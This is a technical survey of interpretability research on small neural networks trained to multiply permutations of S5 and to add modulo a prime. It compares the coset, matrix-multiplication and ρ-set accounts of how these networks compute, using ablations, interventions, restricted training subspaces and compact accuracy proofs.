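S5 has seven irreps: the trivial and sign irreps, two of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, the order of the group. The *standard* irrep, of dimension 4, comes from the 5×5 permutation matrices just as the two-dimensional irrep of S3 comes from the 3×3 ones, and its character is again the number of fixed objects minus 1. Multiplying each standard matrix by the permutation's sign gives the other four-dimensional irrep. All but the trivial and sign irreps are faithful.

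Chughtai and colleagues first compared the logits of one trained network with the characters, over all combinations of a, b and c. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in 1.7 million logits. Replacing the logits with this two-character fit reduced the test loss by 70%.

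The embeddings are just as sparse. Each embedding matrix could have rank 120 but has rank 17, with 16 from the entries of the standard irrep and 1 from the sign irrep. The standard irrep accounts for 93% of both input embeddings and the sign irrep for the other 7%. A random embedding would have about 13% of its size in the standard irrep's 16 dimensions. In the unembedding, 6% lies outside these two irreps. During training, each irrep appeared abruptly and at about the same time in all three matrices. The sign irrep appeared after about 250 steps and the standard irrep after about 50,000.

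Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) found a similar concentration in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, which followed the set-up of Stander and colleagues. In their runs, a median of 0.905 of the embedding ended up in the 16-dimensional subspace of one of the two four-dimensional irreps.

Of the 128 hidden neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' network, 119 use only the standard irrep, 7 use only the sign irrep and 2 never fire. In the standard neurons' outputs, ρ(a) explains 39.6% of the variance, ρ(b) 37.1% and ρ(ab) 11.3%, which leaves 12.1% unexplained. The ρ(ab) component, which encodes the product, is small, but the ablations show that the network depends on it.

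| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) directions from the neurons' outputs | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) directions | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons' outputs with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 17 irrep directions of the unembedding | 12% lower than the original |
| Keep only the rest of the unembedding | 4.80 |

Without the standard ρ(ab) directions, the network does worse than guessing uniformly among the 120 candidates, which gives a loss of 4.79. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions, which carry most of the variance, made no difference to the loss. The sign irrep is much less important but still lowers the loss by a factor of several hundred. It could not solve the task alone. Jeong and colleagues calculate that a network given only the parity of a and b can be right on at most one pair in 60, because 60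 permutations share each parity.

The sign neurons are the one place where Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication through the ReLUs. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four kinds of neuron suffice:

```
ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)  =  |s + t| − |s − t|  =  2st
```

The unembedding supplies the minus signs. The formula is exact only because s and t are always 1 or −1. Chughtai and colleagues expected something similar for the standard irrep and gave a ReLU formula that multiplies two numbers when each is −1, 0 or 1. That formula needs a constant inside every ReLU, which the embeddings would have to provide because the hidden layer has no bias term. The researchers did not show that the 119 standard neurons work this way.

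The 84.8% figure was also unusually high. In three more S5 networks with the same architecture, the characters explained between 39% and 60% of the variance in the logits, compared with 93% to 98% for addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLUs, which can only approximate a matrix product and add other terms to the logits. The networks' accuracy barely depends on those terms, but a full account of the computation would have to identify them.

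### Sorting products into cosets

Stander and colleagues also began with the group Fourier transform and found neurons concentrated on single irreps. They changed their approach after plotting histograms of the pre-activations. In one neuron, the contribution of input a to the pre-activation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a 20-element subgroup of S5. Almost every other neuron had the same property for some subgroup.

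Parity is the simplest case. The even permutations form the subgroup A5, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. A neuron that computes ReLU(sign(a) − sign(b)) fires only if a is even and b is odd, in which case the product is odd. If the neuron does not fire, the product is even in two of the three remaining cases. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for parity.

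Apart from {e} and S5 itself, A5 is the only normal subgroup of S5. For the other subgroups, the neurons rely on the cosets that conjugate subgroups share. Stander and colleagues illustrate this with the subgroup that leaves 1 in place and the subgroup that leaves 5 in place. With ab read as "first b, then a", their neuron adds these two numbers:

| j | Number looked up from b, if b sends 1 to j | Number looked up from a, if a sends j to 5 |
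|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

For each j, the permutations b that send 1 to j form a left coset of the subgroup fixing 1, and the permutations a that send j to 5 form a right coset of the subgroup fixing 5. The numbers for a and b cancel exactly when they come from the same row, meaning that b sends 1 to some j and a sends that j to 5. The pre-activation is therefore 0 exactly when ab sends 1 to 5.

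The ReLU discards part of this information. If b sends 1 to 2 and a sends 4 to 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires. If b sends 1 to 4 and a sends 2 to 5, the sum is −4 and the neuron outputs zero, although the product does not send 1 to 5 in this case either. Of the 25 combinations of rows, 5 give zero, 10 a positive sum and 10 a negative one. When the neuron fires, the product does not send 1 to 5, but when it outputs zero, the product may or may not do so. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires for the 10 combinations with a negative sum, and together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum.

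Such pairs of neurons can identify the product by elimination. Suppose a network has one pair for each of the 25 statements "ab sends i to j", and a pair that fires lowers the logits of all candidates that send i to j. The five pairs that could lower the correct product's logit do not fire. Any other candidate differs from ab on at least two objects, and a pair lowers its logit for each of them. Stander and colleagues found that the unembedding uses the neurons in almost exactly this way, and they note that the construction also works for the other subgroups of S5 except A5.

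To find coset neurons systematically, they defined a measure of how strongly a function f on the group concentrates on the cosets of a subgroup H:

```
           sum over the cosets of H of  (variance of f within the coset)
C_H(f)  =  --------------------------------------------------------------
                      variance of f over the whole group
```

The measure is 0 if f is constant on every coset. It is 1 if H is the whole group. The numerator is a sum and not an average, so a score below 1 is harder to reach than it may look. For a subgroup with five cosets, the variance within a coset must average less than a fifth of the total. Random weights would typically score about 2 or more for every subgroup between {e} and the whole group. (The search has to leave out {e}, whose one-element cosets give 0 for any function.)

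The neuron with the 20-element subgroup scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. Stander and colleagues then searched all 156 subgroups of S5, and all 1,455 of S6, for the one with the lowest score. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of these scored below 10⁻⁶.

Removing the S5 neurons that failed the threshold of 1 left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, but this is a weak test because hardly any neurons failed. A stricter threshold of 10⁻⁵ is more informative. The median network had 24 neurons at or above it and still answered every pair correctly without them.

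McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that pre-activations also concentrate on cosets, or approximate cosets, in networks trained on dihedral groups, the symmetries of regular polygons. Earlier work on S5 also showed a trace of this pattern. When Chughtai and colleagues plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, the points formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup changed from run to run, and because the plotting method is random, they could not tell whether the clusters meant anything.

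### Where the accounts disagree

Stander and colleagues reviewed each piece of evidence for matrix multiplication. They could not find irrep matrices in the embeddings or unembedding, except for the sign irrep. They did confirm that the weights concentrate on particular irreps, but they attribute this to the cosets.

The neuron for "1 to 5" shows how one set of weights can fit both descriptions. Let P(a) be the 5×5 permutation matrix of a, with a 1 in row 5 and column j if a sends j to 5. The number that the neuron looks up from a is then

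```
−4·P₅₁(a) − 2·P₅₂(a) + 0·P₅₃(a) + 2·P₅₄(a) + 4·P₅₅(a)
```

Each entry of P is a constant plus a combination of entries of the standard irrep. The five coefficients add up to zero, so the constants cancel and only the standard irrep remains. Neurons of this kind could span the 16 dimensions that Chughtai and colleagues measured without any neuron holding an individual matrix entry. An embedding that spans those dimensions still lets a linear map recover the whole matrix ρ(a), so whether the network "stores" the matrix is partly a question of wording. The substantive disagreement is over what the hidden layer does next.

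The logits do not settle the matter either. Stander and colleagues agree that they correlate with characters, but explain this by the number of cosets that contain both ab and c. For the subgroups that fix one object, this number is exactly the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1. The relevant cosets are the sets of all permutations that send i to j, so ab and c share one for every object that they send to the same place. There are as many of these objects as there are objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, and that number is the standard character plus 1. With five objects, the count is 5 and the character 4 if c equals ab, and the count is 3 and the character 2 if they differ by a swap. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for conjugate subgroups whose membership functions involve only the trivial irrep and one other. The count is then built from the same irrep as the character,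 so the two can correlate even if the network never multiplies matrices.

The same ambiguity affects the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, whereas Stander and colleagues found no sign that the layer multiplies matrices, again except for the sign irrep. These findings can both be correct, because whether ab sends 1 to 5 is itself an entry of the permutation matrix of ab, so neurons that detect cosets also carry information about ρ(ab). Removing the ρ(ab) directions would ruin either a network of coset detectors or one that multiplies matrices. The ablations on S5 are therefore strong evidence that the network needs those directions, but little evidence of how it computes the values along them.

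Other observations do favour the coset account. The matrix-multiplication account does not predict that pre-activations will be constant on cosets, and most combinations of an irrep's entries are not constant on them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard character as an example. It reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than {e}.

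Stander and colleagues also compared the neurons' output weights. Neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons that shared only a family of conjugate subgroups had a correlation of about zero, even though they often used the same irrep. They conclude that the network groups its neurons by coset. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than the 0.81, because different entries of an irrep's matrix are also uncorrelated functions. They also ran interventions, such as replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, and consider the results hard to reconcile with matrix multiplication.

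Their last argument is that the two accounts cannot be the same account in different words, because subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups and 7 irreps, and S12 has over ten billion subgroups and 77 irreps. Setting aside the trivial irrep, the function that marks membership in a subgroup may need one irrep or several:

| Subgroup of S5 | Elements | Irreps in its membership function |
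|---|---|---|
| Even permutations (A5) | 60 | sign, 100% |
| Permutations fixing one object | 24 | standard, 100% |
| The 20-element subgroup | 20 | one five-dimensional irrep, 100% |
| Even permutations fixing one object | 12 | standard, 44%; standard times sign, 44%; sign, 11% |
| Symmetries of a square | 8 | standard, 29%; each five-dimensional irrep, 36% |

The symmetries of a pentagon form a ten-element subgroup of S5. The neurons associated with this subgroup used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in others. The matrix-multiplication account counts these as two circuits, although Stander and colleagues regard their behaviour as identical. The behaviour is the same in that both kinds of neuron sort permutations into the same cosets, but they must assign different values to those cosets, because functions from different irreps are orthogonal.

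### What each account leaves open

Wu and colleagues separated the two observations from the two proposed algorithms. They call a function on the group *irrep sparse* if it is a combination of the matrix entries of one irrep, and *coset concentrated* if it is constant on the cosets of some subgroup other than {e}. Neither property implies the other, and all the networks they examined had both. They therefore accept what each team observed about individual neurons, but argue that neither team explains how the neurons combine to compute the product. Their own ρ-set account tries to explain this.

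The matrix-multiplication account does not explain step 2 for any irrep of dimension greater than 1. It specifies what goes into the ReLUs and what should come out, but not how they compute one from the other. A standard neuron could read any of infinitely many combinations of the 16 entries of ρ(a), and the account does not identify which combinations would make the ReLUs produce ρ(ab).

The coset account is more specific about single neurons but leaves many of the weights undetermined. In the neuron for "1 to 5", any five different numbers could replace 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as long as the numbers for a are their negatives. The sum would still be zero exactly when the product sends 1 to 5. Some choices would work badly, though. With 4 and 3.99 in the first two rows, for example, the neuron would barely respond to some products that do not send 1 to 5. The account also allows many choices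 of output weights, since it requires only that they be lower for candidates inside the coset than for those outside. It leaves out the bias that the networks studied by Wu and colleagues add to the logits.

It also fails to explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. For the subgroups that fix one object, any values that sum to zero guarantee a single irrep. The even permutations that fix one object have ten cosets, and almost any ten values that sum to zero would mix three irreps. Trained neurons do not mix irreps in this way. Stander and colleagues write that they have no explanation for this, and suggest that training may favour weights that maximise the right answer's lead over the others. A later theorem by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, addresses part of the question. It shows that if the neurons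 square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, idealised training on the full table drives each neuron towards a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate).

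## Interventions on trained networks and on training

Two accounts that fit the same weights may still imply different effects from changing them. Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained S5 networks in ways that should either break a coset-based circuit or leave it intact, and every result matched their expectations. Wu and colleagues then got similar results from networks to which the coset account cannot apply. Jeong, Kim and Hwang instead intervened on training, by limiting the functions of a and b that a network could use.

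### Altering trained S5 networks

In the coset account, each neuron receives one number determined by a and another determined by b, and the two cancel exactly when the product ab lies in the neuron's coset. Stander and colleagues derived four tests from this.

The first intervention exchanged the left and right embeddings. One should record membership in right cosets and the other in left cosets, so they should not be interchangeable. Accuracy fell to 1%, close to the rate for guessing among 120 candidates.

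They then reversed the signs of the two contributions to the pre-activation. Reversing both left accuracy at 100%, because numbers that cancelled before still cancel. Reversing only one, on either side, reduced accuracy to 0%, because numbers that cancelled before no longer do. For example, 4 and −4 become 4 and 4, so neurons fire for products inside their coset.

The third test replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. Unlike a ReLU, an absolute value is zero only when the two numbers cancel. Accuracy was 100% and the mean loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never trained with this nonlinearity. Stander and colleagues took the improvement as evidence against the matrix-multiplication account, which in their view does not predict it.

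Finally, they added random noise to the neurons. If zero is the threshold for coset membership, raising the neurons' values should do more harm than lowering them, because raising them would activate neurons that should be inactive. Noise with a mean of 1 reduced accuracy to 88%, while noise with a mean of −1 reduced it only to 98%.

### The same tests where there are no cosets to use

These results support the coset account only to the extent that networks working in some other way would have given different results. Wu and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Their cosets are single elements or the whole group, so a network cannot solve the task by sorting sums into cosets of intermediate size. They trained 128 networks on this task and made the same changes to them. Training was shorter than for the S5 networks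 and the initial loss was higher, so only the direction of each effect is comparable.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse left sign | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse right sign | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
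| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise, mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.9% | 0.83 |
| Noise, mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Noise, mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Each agreement can be explained without cosets. Swapping the embeddings leaves the hidden layer's weights in place, so each embedding passes through weights that were trained with the other one. This ruins performance even on addition, where the order of a and b makes no difference.

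The trigonometric formulas for modular addition are enough to explain the results of the sign tests. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution negates the cos(w(a+b−c)) term in the logits, which moves the right answer from first place to last. Reversing both signs restores it. Matrix multiplication would produce the same pattern on S5, since (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)) = ρ(ab), while a single reversal gives −ρ(ab) and hence the lowest score for the right answer. The sign tests therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts, although they were meant to help do so.

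Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowers the loss of a network that already ranks the right answer first, which seemed the most distinctive result. A ReLU can be written as ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. Yip and colleagues had shown for modular addition that the x/2 part integrates to zero over evenly spread phases, and Wu and colleagues found that it also sums to zero in their ρ-set account of S5. Only |x|/2 then affects the answer, so using |x| instead roughly doubles the logits and makes the network more confident in the right answer.

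The size of the fall in loss also fits, because doubling the logits roughly squares the loss when it is small and comes mostly from one wrong answer. The square of 0.071 is 0.005, and the observed loss is 0.0045. For S5, the square is about 4 × 10⁻¹², ten times the observed value, which is reasonable agreement for a rule of thumb applied to averages over 128 networks.

The noise results follow from the shape of the ReLU. Raising a pre-activation changes the output of an active neuron and can activate an inactive one, while lowering it affects only active neurons.

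None of this shows that the coset account is wrong about S5. Wu and colleagues conclude that failing such interventions could be strong evidence against an account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it. The problem extends beyond groups. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in experiments on small networks, many different circuits pass strict causal tests perfectly, and any given circuit has several valid interpretations. An intervention can decide between matrix multiplication and cosets only if the two accounts predict different results for it.

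### Subspaces that respect the task's symmetry

Jeong and colleagues asked which functions of a and b a network needs to generalise at all. They projected the one-hot inputs onto a chosen subspace before the embedding, and usually projected the output weights as well. The network could then use only functions from that subspace throughout training.

To choose the subspace, they used a standard formula that builds a projector from a character. For an irrep ρ of dimension d and a group of n elements, the projector is an n×n matrix with these entries (for a complex character, take the complex conjugate):

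```
P_ρ[x, y] = (d/n) · χ(x y⁻¹)
```

It keeps the part of a function that consists of matrix entries of ρ and removes everything else. What remains is a block of d² dimensions. In S3, with the elements in the order e, r, r², s₁, s₂, s₃, the three projectors split the one-hot list for e as follows:

```
(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)  =  1/6 · (1,  1,  1,  1,  1,  1)      trivial
                     + 1/6 · (1,  1,  1, −1, −1, −1)      sign
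                     + 1/3 · (2, −1, −1,  0,  0,  0)      two-dimensional
```

For addition modulo n, the projector for one frequency keeps the cosine and sine at that frequency. The group's multiplication table determines all the characters, so the blocks can be computed before training starts.

A symmetry of the task justifies working with whole blocks. Renaming every a as ga and every b as bh, for fixed elements g and h, turns each product ab into g(ab)h. Only the names have changed, so multiplication on either side should preserve any subspace determined by the task alone. Jeong and colleagues prove that the only projectors with this property are sums of the P_ρ, with complex irreps included in conjugate pairs.

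The proof starts from the fact that a matrix that commutes with every right multiplication is a weighted sum of left multiplications. If it also commutes with every left multiplication, the weights must be equal on any two elements g and hgh⁻¹, so they are a combination of characters. Because applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, each P_ρ must be either fully present or absent. Symmetry on one side alone is not enough, because it allows subspaces that contain only part of a block.

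Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is classical. It also concerns only the task, not the training, because gradient descent need not end in a subspace that respects the symmetry.

A *target subspace* is the subspace of any faithful set of irreps, with every block complete. For S5, the two smallest target subspaces each have 16 of the 120 dimensions. One comes from the standard irrep and the other from the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between these *tied* irreps. The construction requires the group to act directly on the inputs, as it does with one-hot lists, so it does not apply when the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder. For tasks without algebraic structure, the target subspace is undefined.

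### A ceiling on accuracy

The *kernel* K of the permitted irreps is the set of group elements that all of them send to the identity matrix. If the irreps are not jointly faithful, K contains more than the identity element. Two elements in the same coset of K then have identical embeddings, so later layers cannot distinguish them.

The network can multiply correctly on at most 1/|K| of input pairs, where K is the kernel of the representation, whatever its architecture and however long it trains. If a ranges over one coset of K and b ranges over one coset, there are |K|² input pairs. Their products fill a single coset of |K| elements, and each product occurs |K| times. The network must give all these pairs the same answer, so it can be right on at most |K| of them. For the sign irrep of S5, the kernel consists of the 60 even permutations, so the limit is one pair in 60.

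Jeong and colleagues compared such ceilings with the final accuracy of 163 restricted configurations on 17 groups. The operations were multiplication, conjugation (aba⁻¹), the commutator a⁻¹b⁻¹ab and the squared conjugation (aba⁻¹)². Conjugation has the same ceiling as multiplication, while the other two need a separate count. In the 157 configurations whose kernel contained more than the identity, final accuracy differed from the computed ceiling by an average of 3.0% of the ceiling's value, and never by more than a fifth. More than half finished above the ceiling, by up to 8%, because the ceiling is for all pairs, while the test set is a random sample of them. None exceeded the ceiling for its own test pairs.

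With only the trivial and sign irreps available, all ten S5 networks answered exactly 149 of the 8,640 held-out pairs correctly. The projected output weights give all 60 candidates of one parity the same logit, so a fixed rule for breaking ties selects the answer. Other random splits of the table changed the number of held-out pairs this rule gets right, and the networks matched the new number each time.

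No network exceeded the ceiling, as the proof guarantees, but the experiments show that trained networks come close to using all the information the restriction leaves them. Jeong and colleagues also describe the delay before grokking as a search for the target subspace, though they acknowledge that these experiments test the ceiling and not that claim.

### Training in 16 of 120 dimensions

Twenty unrestricted S5 networks fitted their training data by step 400 but took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on held-out pairs. Restricted to the 16-dimensional block of the standard irrep, ten networks reached it at a median of 150 steps, before they had fitted the training data. Other subspaces did much worse:

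| Subspace | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Median step at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 120 | 100% | 100% | 64,050 |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% | never |
| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% | never |
| Cosets of one subgroup | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | never |
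| Those cosets, completed to whole blocks | 17 | 100% | 100% | 150 |

The result for the random subspace shows that not every 16-dimensional subspace works. The accuracy ceiling does not explain why half of the target subspace fails, because that half still distinguishes every element. Jeong and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the character score. If a network keeps only k of the d indices over which the two matrices are multiplied, the right answer's score drops from d to k and many other terms disappear. This calculation assumes that the network scores candidates by characters, which has not been established for trained networks. The directions taken from a trained network are nearly an exception, since they pass the 95% threshold and stall near 97%.

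The failure of the five cosets is not evidence against the coset account, because they are the cosets of only one subgroup, which fixes one object. If a network receives only the coset of each input, a fifth of the coset pairs leave 24 equally likely products and the rest leave 96. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1/60, which matches the observed 1.7%. The circuit that Stander and colleagues describe uses all 25 statements of the form "ab sends i to j". The corresponding functions span the trivial and standard blocks together, which are the 17 dimensions of the completed version that worked as well as the target subspace.

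The restriction shows that the functions in the standard block are sufficient and that several alternatives of similar or smaller size are not. It cannot show how the neurons combine those functions, because coset detectors and matrix multiplication can both use the same 16 dimensions.

Projecting the weights onto the subspace only once, at the start, still gave 95% accuracy within 270 steps, so the speed-up does not depend on holding the network there throughout training. It does not depend on weight decay either, since restricted networks without it needed 200 steps, while unrestricted ones failed to generalise in 100,000. Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven other groups. Where unrestricted training succeeded, restricted training was 5 times (S6) to 1,032 times (a group of 108 elements) faster. Restriction also usually helped in transformers with up to twelve layers,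 though in one six-layer run the unrestricted network generalised first. Because the method builds in knowledge of the group, Jeong and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic tool and not as a way to train faster.

### Moving the embeddings towards the target

A restricted network can only use the target subspace, so its success does not show what happens in ordinary training. To study ordinary training, Jeong and colleagues measured *alignment*, the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the target subspace. Random embeddings have an alignment of about 0.133.

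In the unrestricted runs, median alignment was 0.545 around the time test accuracy reached 95%, compared with 0.905 at the end of training. Eight of the twenty networks never exceeded an alignment of 0.57 and still answered every pair correctly. Ordinary networks evidently need much of the target subspace but don't have to stay within it. For much of the delay, the sign irrep accounted for most of the part of the logits that characters explain (0.96 of it at step 10,000), despite its low ceiling. The standard irrep overtook it only near the end.

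All twenty networks learned the standard irrep and none learned the irrep tied with it, even when the tied irrep started with the larger alignment. This preference is easy to overturn. Raising the tied irrep's initial alignment to 0.15 changed the outcome in three of ten runs, and raising it to 0.18 changed it in all five. Jeong and colleagues write that the reason for the preference is unknown, although the ρ-set account suggests it may be the number of neurons each irrep requires.

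They also rotated the initial embeddings to thirteen levels of alignment α between 0.14 and 0.995, without changing their size. The median time to generalise fell steadily as α rose, and a power law with a floor fitted it best:

```
steps to 95%  ≈  459 + 99.5 · α^(−3.22)
```

When fitted only to the rotated runs, the same form predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary training, within 1.4% of the observed median. This was a short extrapolation, because the lowest rotated level, 0.14, was close to the 0.133 of an ordinary start. However, the alternatives that Jeong and colleagues had fixed in advance missed by 29% or more. Rotating towards a random 16-dimensional subspace had no clear effect. Jeong and colleagues have not established a mechanism for the formula, and its exponent varied between 3.16 and 4.18 across fits and data splits.

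To test whether alignment causes progress or is only a by-product of it, they paused twenty ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7 and resumed training. Across paired runs, the networks generalised a median of 2.40 times sooner. Rotating the embeddings by the same angle towards a random subspace gave a factor of 1.10, and for every seed the network generalised sooner with the rotation towards the target. When they paused the runs at step 30,000 instead, the factors were 1.35 and 1.07.

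This is good evidence that alignment affects the delay, because the two rotations differ only in direction. It also suggests that other factors matter. The fitted formula predicts that a network starting at an alignment of 0.7 will generalise about 80 times sooner than an ordinary one, but the same alignment at step 5,000 sped up generalisation by a factor of only 2.40. By then the rest of the network had fitted the training data with different embeddings, and presumably had to change too.

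### Changing the loss or the architecture

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) also suggests that the available functions matter. Howe trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97, with an extra loss term that rewards the network for giving similar internal vectors to training pairs in the same class. Howe varied only how the pairs were divided into classes and counted how many runs generalised within 50,000 steps.

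| Pairs in the same class | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| Same sum a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random classes of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |

A network can compute the difference between a and b from the same sines and cosines as the sum, even though the difference is the wrong answer to the task. Random classes can only be memorised. To test whether any learnable classes would have worked, Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, grouped pairs by the size of a and b, in bands of ten. These classes are easy to learn but do not suit periodic functions, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised. As in the S5 experiments, whether an arrangement of the inputs helps or harms depends on the functions it requires.

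Howe's evidence on speed is weaker. At the strongest setting, six of ten runs were faster than the matching ordinary run, one by a factor of 2.75, but two did not generalise in time. All ten runs without the extra term generalised, so even with the correct classes the term made success less reliable. The first paper reported a median speed-up of 8.6 times when the overall size of the weights was also held fixed. The second paper corrected the emphasis, because ordinary training was just as fast at the best weight size, and the extra term mainly made the speed less sensitive to that size.

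Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the architecture by forcing a transformer's internal vectors to have length 1 and bounding its logits. This removed the delay in generalisation for addition and multiplication modulo 113, so training and test accuracy rose together from the start. On S5, networks with the same constraints fitted the training data perfectly, but none generalised within the training period. Yildirim attributes the contrast to geometry, since a sphere suits the circles of modular addition better than the discrete cosets of S5. The experiment shows that the benefit depends on the task, but it does not isolate cosets as the reason, because S5 also has higher-dimensional irreps and is non-commutative.

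## Accuracy proofs built from an explanation

The interventions on S5 could not distinguish coset detectors from matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, checking whether each account of a network's weights could be used to prove the network accurate without running it on every input. With their own ρ-set account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained on S5. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of these networks, and the matrix-multiplication account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained, gave no useful guarantee.

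### What a compact proof measures

Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, while proving that its accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Knowing how the network works should make it possible to guarantee an accuracy close to the true one with much less computation than checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using such *compact proofs* to measure understanding. By this measure, a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability results, treats the method as a joint test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

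A proof must assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most. An ordinary ablation instead replaces those parts with zeros or averages.

Gross and colleagues built such proofs for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The more of this explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed and the lower the accuracy it guaranteed.

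| What the proof uses | Operations | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network, which limit the check to sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the assumed pattern. The main obstacle to tight guarantees was small errors with no known structure. When several approximated matrices are multiplied, the proof has to allow for their errors reinforcing one another, so the bound can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

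### Vectors that an irrep permutes

A *ρ-set* is a finite set of vectors that every matrix ρ(g) of an irrep ρ permutes. The three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep of S3, and the corners of a tetrahedron form one for the standard irrep of S4. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S4, and an icosahedron from one trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

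For the standard irrep of S5, the ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They are easiest to write as lists of five numbers that add up to zero:

```
v₁ = ( 4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5)
v₂ = (−1/5,  4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5)      and so on up to v₅
```

A permutation that sends object i to place j sends vᵢ to vⱼ.

In the ρ-set account, a circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair (v, v′) of vectors from the set, including the pairs with v = v′. All its neurons share one further vector p. With vᵀw for the dot product of v and w, the weights are, up to scale:

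```
from input a:      f(a) =   vᵀ ρ(a) p
from input b:      g(b) = − pᵀ ρ(b) v′
to candidate c:    u(c) = − vᵀ ρ(c) v′
```

Several neurons may share the work for one pair, but the total weight is the same for every pair.

For S5, p is a list of five numbers that add up to zero, and the formulas become lookups in that list. In the neuron with v = v₅ and v′ = v₁, f(a) is the jth number in p if a sends j to 5, and g(b) is minus the jth number if b sends 1 to j. With p = (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4), this is the neuron for "ab sends 1 to 5" that Stander and colleagues used as their example. The ρ-set account also requires the neurons for all 25 statements of this kind to use the same p, and it fixes the output weights at −4/5 for candidates that send 1 to 5 and 1/5 for the others.

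Wu and colleagues found this structure by examining which combination of ρ's entries each neuron uses. Each combination can be written as a matrix of coefficients. For S5, all these matrices had a rank of almost exactly one, so two vectors are enough to specify each matrix. Each neuron's output matrix was proportional to the product of its two input matrices, a relation the researchers had guessed from modular addition, where a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases. By clustering the vectors, they then found the small sets that ρ permutes.

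### Why the right answer wins

Adding up the neurons of one circuit gives

```
logit(c) = − sum over v, v′ of  vᵀ ρ(c) v′ · ReLU( vᵀ ρ(a) p − pᵀ ρ(b) v′ )
```

Now let w = ρ(a⁻¹)v and w′ = ρ(b)v′. Because ρ only permutes the set, w and w′ run through the same vectors as v and v′ in a different order. The sum can therefore run over w and w′ instead:

```
logit(c) = − sum over w, w′ of  wᵀ ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) w′ · ReLU( pᵀ(w − w′) )
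```

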